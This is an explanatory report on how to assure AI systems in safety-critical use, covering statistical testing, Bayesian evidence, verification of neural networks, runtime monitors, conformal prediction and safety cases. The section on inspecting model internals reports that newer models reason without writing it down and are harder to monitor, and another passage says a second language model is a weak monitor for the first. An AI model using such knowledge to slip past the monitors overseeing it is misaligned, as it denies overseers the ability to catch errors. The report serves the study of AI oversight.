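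Aviation has even stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Such a strict target has a practical basis. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

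Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 16 days. The discharge tool can also produce a year's drafts in far less than a year. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, and checking a discharge summary takes far longer than producing it. Where ordinary software can check the answer, as with a patient's age or an appointment date, the provider can feasibly test against limits hundreds of times stricter.

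An error-free test is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, who has seen it run for a time *t*₀ without failure, should expect it to run for a further time *t* without failure with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a test period with no severe errors, the chance that an equally long period of use will also have none is one in two. After 29,956 clean drafts, the chance that the illustrative hospital's next 73,000 drafts, a year's output, will have no severe errors is about 29%. Even if some occur, the provider may still be keeping its promise, because the limit allows about seven a year. A hospital told that testing found no severe errors could easily expect none in use.

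The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

The calculations so far leave out what the provider knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge by starting with a "prior", a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes about the error rate, and updating it with the test results.

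*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the classical and Bayesian approaches. The classical test limits the chance that a bad tool will pass. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a tool is good, given that it passed, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. This analysis starts from a prior, which might rest on simulations or the system's design. Self-driving cars, for example, usually have simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle, and engineers may be able to verify those by conventional methods even though they cannot verify the learned parts that way.

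The main objection is that nobody knows enough to write down a complete prior distribution. An assessor may believe that a system probably meets its target, but the prior also assigns a probability to every other error rate, and the assessor usually picks those for mathematical convenience. This does little harm when there is plenty of data, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion can depend heavily on these unjustified assumptions when the test has produced no failures.

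Their remedy is to ask the assessor only for a partial belief, such as "I am 80% sure that the error rate is below this figure". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose the provider designed the discharge tool to make at most one severe error in 100,000 drafts, a tenth of the promised limit. The most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability on an error rate just above the promised limit, because error-free drafts rule out higher rates more easily. The table shows how many error-free drafts the assessor would then need to be 95% sure that the tool meets the promised limit.

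| Belief before the test that the tool meets its design target | Error-free drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 80% sure needs over 12,000 fewer drafts than the classical test requires. But one who starts out 95% sure doesn't need a test at all, which is what worries critics of the Bayesian approach.

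Zhao and colleagues also warn that naive attempts at caution can make the result too optimistic. An assessor with an 80% belief might think it prudent to assume that a tool that misses its target does so badly, with a severe error in one draft in 1,000. About 1,600 error-free drafts would then be enough, because a tool that bad would probably have made a severe error by then. But those drafts provide very little evidence about whether the tool only just exceeds the limit.

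The provider therefore has to justify its initial belief, and a good record gives less support than it might seem to. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* previous projects. An observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify a 90% belief this way, the provider would need eight previous tools that had all met the same design target, and for a 95% belief it would need 18. It would also have to know that each tool had met the target, which for a target of one in 100,000 means nearly 300,000 error-free drafts per tool. The earlier tools would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between software products.

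Expert analysis cannot safely replace a track record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses used to show that accidents are sufficiently unlikely "are so often wrong". But ignoring prior evidence is unrealistic. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the Bayesian study's co-authors pointed out that nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that give some confidence before it is driven, but conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. A provider that uses prior evidence should publish its initial belief with the test results, so that a sceptical hospital can substitute its own.

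### Why good scores mislead

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers have no method for converting a result from one environment into a result for another.

One example is a model from Epic, a US supplier of hospital records software, that warned doctors when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At an alert level within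 the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, as a hospital should do before using it. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it also means that a hospital could not use Epic's reported figures to predict how the model would perform without that tuning. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was revising the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. The Michigan results therefore apply to the original model, and each later version needs its own validation at each hospital.

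A test that tries each case only once can also mislead, as the benchmark of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues showed. Repetition alone lowered scores only slightly. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on one try, and 94% to 97.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. Requiring the same success on all four variants of a question lowered the scores much more, to about 86%. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although the models nearly always answered the other three correctly.

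This affects some claims more than others. For a promise about the share of drafts that contain an error, one draft from each randomly chosen record is enough, because the sample includes the variation. But a doctor who tries the tool on one patient with conflicting doses and gets a correct draft can't safely conclude that it can handle conflicting doses in general. To support that conclusion, the provider would have to test many such records, worded in different ways, several times each.

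Small error rates also compound over the steps of a task. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and a task has 50 steps, the chance that it completes all of them correctly is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. To reach 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. The same calculation applies to a letter with 50 facts. An agent may do better than 61% if it checks its work or if its errors cluster in a few difficult tasks. Because the per-step figure does not determine the result, the provider should test complete tasks and complete letters.

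Success on hard cases does not imply success on easy ones. A teacher can assume that a student who solves difficult equations can also count the objects in a picture, but Kelly and colleagues found that this inference fails for AI models. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76%, and most accurate on visual ones, at 84%. The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on the visual ones. The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Questions that all four human raters had answered correctly were no easier for the models than questions that one rater had got wrong.

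A provider should test the discharge tool on routine overnight stays as well as complicated patients, in the same proportion as the hospital sees them, because a tool that handles complicated cases may still fail on simple ones. It should also test with the settings that customers will use. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the model's score for consistent success on mathematical questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If a provider tests at high effort but sells the tool at low effort to save money, its results won't show how reliably the tool works for customers.

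### Comparisons with people in real use

Even a large, representative test before release measures only the system. In use, the result also depends on how people respond to the system's output. The best way to measure the combined effect is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to a service with or without AI assistance.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of such a trial in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women having mammograms in Sweden to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, with suspicious areas marked. Interim results had shown that the AI procedure cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

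The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. This measure partly solves the problem of reviewers who overlook errors, because many of the cancers that screening misses eventually cause symptoms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%, but the statistical uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-assisted screening was not substantially worse, but even 106,000 women were too few to show that it reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

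The trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in Sweden, so a hospital with different machines or less experienced radiologists would need further evidence. A provider could run a similar trial of the discharge tool by randomly choosing which patients' letters start as AI drafts, then comparing how often family doctors prescribe the wrong medicine to each group.

There is far more data on self-driving cars, but it isn't randomised. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small count, but even if Waymo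 was lucky and would average nine such crashes over that distance, the reduction would still be about 85%.

The human figures come from police records, and adjusting them involves judgement. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal authorities, whereas human drivers do not report all their crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. It also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It does not correct for unreported crashes in the serious-injury comparison, which probably makes its own record look slightly worse than it is.

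An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes qualified. They counted 64 over about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate would match theirs only if the researchers had wrongly excluded well over 100 crashes.

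Claims about Waymo's whole fleet are much better supported than claims about particular cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data on injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction, 90%, and Phoenix one of the smaller ones, 71%. The two analyses cover different periods and count different crashes, but they agree closely on injury crashes across all cities, with reductions of 81% and 82%.

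Critics also question how far the results extend. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that none of its cities gets much snow. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody has suitable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. The data therefore do not show that Waymo's cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers, which is the standard in UK law. Waymo says that these comparisons do not establish whether its system is safe enough, and that it decides this by other means before releasing each version.

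Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their formula requires those miles to be free of deaths. The formula also assumes that the system does not change, but Waymo has updated its software. The death rate it uses covers all US roads, while Waymo drives mainly in cities. Waymo's summary groups deaths with serious injuries, so a reader cannot apply the formula to it directly. Most importantly, the company collected much of this evidence while carrying passengers, so it had to decide to release the system before that evidence existed.

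## Proving properties and enforcing limits during operation

Testing would take too long to establish the lowest failure rates. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range, including inputs that no tester would think to try. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so it guarantees that the system has a particular property only if the description is accurate and the inputs stay within the range.

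### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same classification to every input within a distance ε of *x*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

For a photograph, *x* is a list of colour values from 0 to 255, and the distance is usually the largest change to any single value. If ε is 2, each value can stay the same, or rise or fall by 1 or 2. A person would hardly notice changes this small, but they can make an ordinary network mistake one object for another. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so it has up to 5³⁰⁷² such variants, far too many to test.

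Local robustness does not require correct answers, so a network that classifies every image as a cat is perfectly robust. A proof also covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so a photograph of the same cat from another angle needs its own proof. Researchers therefore report "certified accuracy", the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved robustness.

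Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to two steps. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps classified only 57.2% correctly, and its certified accuracy for changes of that size was 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, so a provider may have to give up some accuracy to get a stronger guarantee. Certified accuracy is still a test result, because it is measured on a sample of images.

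### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A verifier takes the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could produce, rather than trying the inputs one by one.

Consider a tiny network whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and its output is

*y* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Let *y* be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so that the network is right whenever *y* is positive. Each of the two hidden neurons has a value between 0 and 1. One of them is always 0, but the ranges alone do not rule out both being 1, which would make *y* equal to −0.5. The ranges alone therefore do not prove that the network is always right.

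The verifier can show this by splitting the problem into two cases. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0, so *y* is at least 0.5. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0, and *y* is again at least 0.5. So the network is correct for every input in the range.

This method of splitting and recalculating is called branch and bound. The best verifiers also record how each neuron's value depends on the input, which gives tighter ranges and reduces the need to split. Still, each neuron the verifier splits can double the number of cases. A search can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or no answer because time ran out.

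### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its experimental version uses 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier and tested it on ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

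This property is more useful than local robustness because it covers a class of situations that a pilot would recognise. But it concerns only the network, so if a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can give dangerous advice without violating the property.

Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave verifiers less than two minutes for each of the same problems. The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems of many kinds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Researchers proposed the problems with current tools in mind and participants voted on which ones to include, so the winner's 94% success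 rate may not hold for practical problems.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The largest language models have thousands of times more parameters than that classifier. Text also has no obvious ε, since changing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it.

For safeNLP, one set of competition problems, the developers generated variants of a sentence with typing errors, substituted words and new phrasing, and converted each variant into 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants. Such a classifier could screen medical questions before they reach a chatbot. But a patient's wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the software that converts sentences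 into numbers.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail when the system runs. A provider that relies on a verifier should therefore report which one it used and have a second verifier repeat the work.

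### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network does not establish what will happen when people use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components to address this problem. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model takes the place of *D*, the assumptions about the surroundings, in the formula *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*.

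For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe the generators, power lines and demand. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within safe limits. The verifier would have to show that the system's decisions keep it there under every pattern of demand that the world model allows.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Nobody has an accurate mathematical model of a patient, for instance, and a proof based on a wrong model could give false confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only enough detail for the specification in question and can err on the side of caution. The grid model, for example, can allow for any demand up to a generous maximum instead of predicting tomorrow's demand.

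This is a good answer for a grid, but a model that allows too many possibilities causes the same problem as the loose ranges in the tiny network, because the verifier cannot rule out failures that would never happen. A model of a patient that included every possible reaction to a drug would probably make it impossible to prove any treatment safe.

The specification is also hard to write. Engineers can write down a safe frequency range, but nobody has a formula for "harm" that would cover everything people ask a chatbot to do. Supporters can confine the method to narrow uses with measurable outcomes, but that excludes the general-purpose assistants that most people use. Even then, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), treats this as partly a social question and suggests letting affected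 groups deliberate over it.

Critics can also object that AI developers will not wait for such proofs, and events so far support this practical objection. ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would check its proposed actions against a specification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

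### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could write world models and proofs, but cancelled this phase of its Safeguarded AI programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work into tools for building and checking proofs.

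ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and transport, although projects from the first round continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million of backing and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

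The new plan is more modest, and it is more likely to succeed because programmers can describe exactly what a program does, whereas they can only approximate a grid or a hospital. It also has a precedent in a US defence research programme that used formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4. Ammann notes that these components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But a proof that software is secure does not establish that an AI system running on it makes good decisions, so the new plan moves some way from the original question.

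### Cheap proofs and their assumptions

Mathematicians and programmers can write proofs in a formal language and have a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, check them. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks every step. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so an organisation can use a proof written by an AI model it does not trust. The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers, eventually want these verifiers to produce independently checkable proofs too.

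Such proofs used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Its developers needed about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq to prove that the translation is correct.

In 2026, AI models began to do this work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These proofs total 180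 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who knows Lean can check that the formal statement means the same thing, and Lean's kernel can check the proof. But the specification of a hospital's software could fill many pages, and a mistake on any of them might make a valid proof useless.

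*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes whether a verifier is sound from whether a formal specification captures the requirement behind it. Suppose the provider of the illustrative discharge tool proves that the hospital's software never sends a letter unless the signature field is filled. If an administrator writes a script that fills every empty field at midnight, the proof remains valid, but letters that no doctor has approved go out. The provider meant to require a doctor's approval, but its specification required only that the field be filled.

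In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But Ammann reaches much the same conclusion, and her programme funds tools to help people review specifications and find hidden assumptions.

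A proof may assume that the software underneath a program works correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified version of the compression program zlib with many unusual inputs and found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run, which the proof had not covered. A buyer who receives a proof should therefore ask for a list of everything it assumes, and test those parts.

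### Input checks and backup systems

Since nobody can yet prove that a large model's outputs are correct, engineers also limit what the system can do while it runs. The simplest limit is a check on inputs, like the age check that stops the illustrative discharge tool from drafting a letter for a child. A more ambitious check tests whether incoming data fit the model of the system's surroundings that a proof depends on. If demand on the grid exceeds the maximum in that model, the proof no longer applies and the operators need to know at once.

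An organisation can also limit an AI system by adding a simpler backup. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a monitor checks the main controller's decisions and switches control to a backup controller before those decisions become dangerous. This allows the main controller to be a neural network. Engineers need strong evidence that the monitor and the backup work, and they can keep both simple enough to verify.

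The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. For example, a delivery vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, with a backup that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the vehicle covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must hand over control while an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary braking.

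Such an arrangement can make very low failure rates easier to support, including the one failure in 100 million hours that Sifakis considers out of reach for AI components alone. Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop one such command in 100,000. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Confirming that rate by direct testing, with 95% confidence, would require about 300 million hours without a failure. Testing the monitor and backup would require about 300,000 dangerous commands without a miss, which a simulator could supply. But the commands must resemble the ones the controller actually gets wrong. If fog blinds a camera that both the controller and the monitor use, the monitor may miss far more than one dangerous command in 100,000.

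For the same reason, a second language model is a weak monitor for the first. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, even between accurate models from different companies. The discharge tool's backup could instead be ordinary software that copies the medicines and appointments from the record into a template and leaves the doctor to write the explanations.

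### Refusal and referral to a person

A system can also refuse a case and refer it to a person. Researchers measure the result by coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. A provider can usually reduce selective risk by making the system refuse more cases, if the system's confidence is a reasonable guide to its errors. The illustrative specification for the discharge tool therefore limits refusals as well as errors.

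Tan describes a trial in which AI wrote a program that designed part of an aircraft wing. The design passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. But there was too little evidence that the stress calculation was precise enough, so the workflow left those results for an engineer to judge instead of counting them as passes. This was a single demonstration led by Tan, so it illustrates the method but does not show how well it would work elsewhere.

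Referral helps only if the person makes an independent decision. Tan cites research showing that people, including experts, rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. He also cites a study in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. So when the discharge tool rejects its own draft, the hospital should give the doctor the patient's record without the draft.

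### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when a system should refer a case. The system gives a set of possible answers, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose the illustrative discharge tool also suggests when a patient should see the family doctor: within two days, within a week, within a month, or not at all. The model assigns a probability to each option. The provider takes 999 past cases that were not in the model's training data and for which senior doctors have agreed on the right option. For each case, the provider calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. A high score means the model did badly on that case.

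For 95% coverage of the correct answer, the provider sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 950th smallest score is 0.80. For a new patient, the tool keeps every option whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, the tool keeps "within a week" and "within a month". Because two options remain, it refers the decision to a doctor.

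The 95% figure comes from an argument about ranking. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). In 950 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right option stays in the set. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets and more referrals.

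But 95% is an average over all patients. Suppose 90% of patients have routine conditions, and the set contains the right option for 97.5% of them. The other 10% have rare conditions, and for them the figure is only 72.5%. The average is

0.9 × 97.5% + 0.1 × 72.5% = 95%,

so the method has kept its promise although it fails more than a quarter of the patients with rare conditions. The provider can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough cases, but the result is then an average within each group.

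Under the referral rule, the average can also hide a higher error rate among patients who are not referred. Suppose the tool acts alone whenever one option remains, and this happens for half of the patients. If the larger sets always contain the right option, the single options could be wrong 10% of the time and the overall figure would still be 95%. A provider that lets the tool act alone needs to measure the error rate in those cases separately.

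The guarantee fails under drift, because new patients no longer come from the same population as the 999. If the hospital opens a specialist unit and the share of patients with rare conditions rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all patients whose set includes the right option falls from 95% to 87.5%, even if the model performs as before within each group. The calculation does not detect this drop. The provider would have to collect new cases and set the threshold again, as it would after replacing the model.

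### Inspecting a model's internals

All these limits work without looking inside the model, but researchers can also inspect its internal activity while it works. Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. Anthropic considers inspecting internal activity increasingly urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

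Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. His team has also shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to safety problems it can help with sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. The provider of the discharge tool might use such methods to investigate why the model left out a blood thinner, but it could not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the next letter is complete.

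## Building the assurance case

Suppose the provider of the illustrative discharge tool has a specification, almost 60,000 test drafts without a severe error, and a proof about the software that sends the letters. None of these results is enough to decide whether the hospital should switch the tool on. An assurance case brings them together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety, and British operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades.

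### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no more than one draft in 10,000 contains a severe error". *Evidence* is what someone observed, measured or proved, in this case the reviewers' record of clean drafts. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers often leave it out because it seems obvious. The clean drafts support the claim only if they resemble the drafts the hospital will get.

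An argument also relies on *assumptions*, such as that the pharmacist's list of medicines is correct. A good case also records *doubts*, which specialists call defeaters: specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, reviewers in the test may overlook a wrong dose that looks plausible. The provider can answer this doubt by checking whether reviewers catch errors planted in the drafts, or leave it open and let the hospital decide whether it is acceptable.

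In a long document, readers can easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram below it shows how the goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a circle at the bottom refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes at the side hold context, such as the operating conditions, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in 2021, added a way to draw challenges to a goal or to its evidence.

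A reader checks a GSN diagram from the top down, asking whether each goal would have to be true if everything below it were true. The notation makes gaps easier to find, but it does not show how strong the evidence is. For example, a circle labelled "test report" looks the same whether the provider tested 30 drafts or 30,000.

### Four kinds of evidence

Tan's October 2026 framework for AI in safety-critical engineering sorts the support for each condition in an argument into four kinds: mathematical proof, measurement, engineering judgement and organisational decision. In the discharge tool example, the clean drafts are a measurement. If engineers review the code that checks patients' ages and find no fault, their conclusion is engineering judgement. The hospital medical director's approval of the specification is an organisational decision.

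Tan says that evidence "discharges" a condition only when it is a proof. A valid proof covers every case within its scope, so no later observation can overturn it while the formal statement and the software stay the same. Other kinds of evidence can be wrong. A tool that exceeds its limit can still pass a test by luck, and a careful engineer can miss a fault. The medical director's signature shows that someone with authority approved the specification, which may still be wrong. Tan therefore describes conditions supported by these other kinds of evidence as satisfied "with stated evidence", so that the reader knows to look at the evidence.

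Still, proof is not the best evidence for every claim. A proof that every letter has a date at the top matters less to patients than a good measurement of omitted medicines. Tan does not rank the resulting guarantees on a single scale, because they cover different things.

A guarantee can also need several kinds of evidence at once. Tan describes a hypothetical system, similar to the discharge tool, in which AI drafts summaries of inspection records. Engineers judge a sample of drafts and use the results to set a threshold, much as in conformal prediction, and software sends drafts that score below it to a person. The proof that such a method limits the error rate among released drafts holds only if the sample represents future records and the organisation decides to keep the same version of the model. Showing that the sample is representative takes both measurement and judgement. Under Tan's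 rule, the organisation keeps using its existing process without AI if any condition lacks adequate evidence.

### What AMLAS and UL 4600 ask for

An organisation does not have to invent the structure of its case. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is free guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the machine-learning component.
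2. Turn those into requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and check that they capture the original intent.
3. Specify what data the model needs, justify that choice, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model, and record the reasons for the main design choices.
5. Verify the model against its requirements, using data that did not influence its development.
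6. Integrate the model into the system, test it there, and plan for the errors it will still make.

Each stage has a GSN template, which the developer fills in with its own claims and evidence. The completed templates form part of the safety case for the whole system. If a stage produces poor evidence, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

AMLAS was written mainly for models that an organisation trains itself on labelled examples. The provider of the discharge tool buys a general-purpose language model, so it cannot specify the original training data or explain the developer's design choices. It can still complete the other stages, and it should record the missing information as a doubt. More testing of the finished tool compensates for some of the missing information, but it cannot show whether the model's training data included the test records.

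UL 4600 is a US standard that covers whole autonomous products, chiefly vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition appeared in March 2023. The developer must write a safety case that defines acceptable safety for the product, identifies the hazards, and argues that the remaining risks are low enough. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. The case must also cover topics such as interaction with people, software engineering, data, maintenance and the tools used in development. The developer must choose indicators that would reveal a false claim in the case once the product is in use, and have an independent assessor examine the case.

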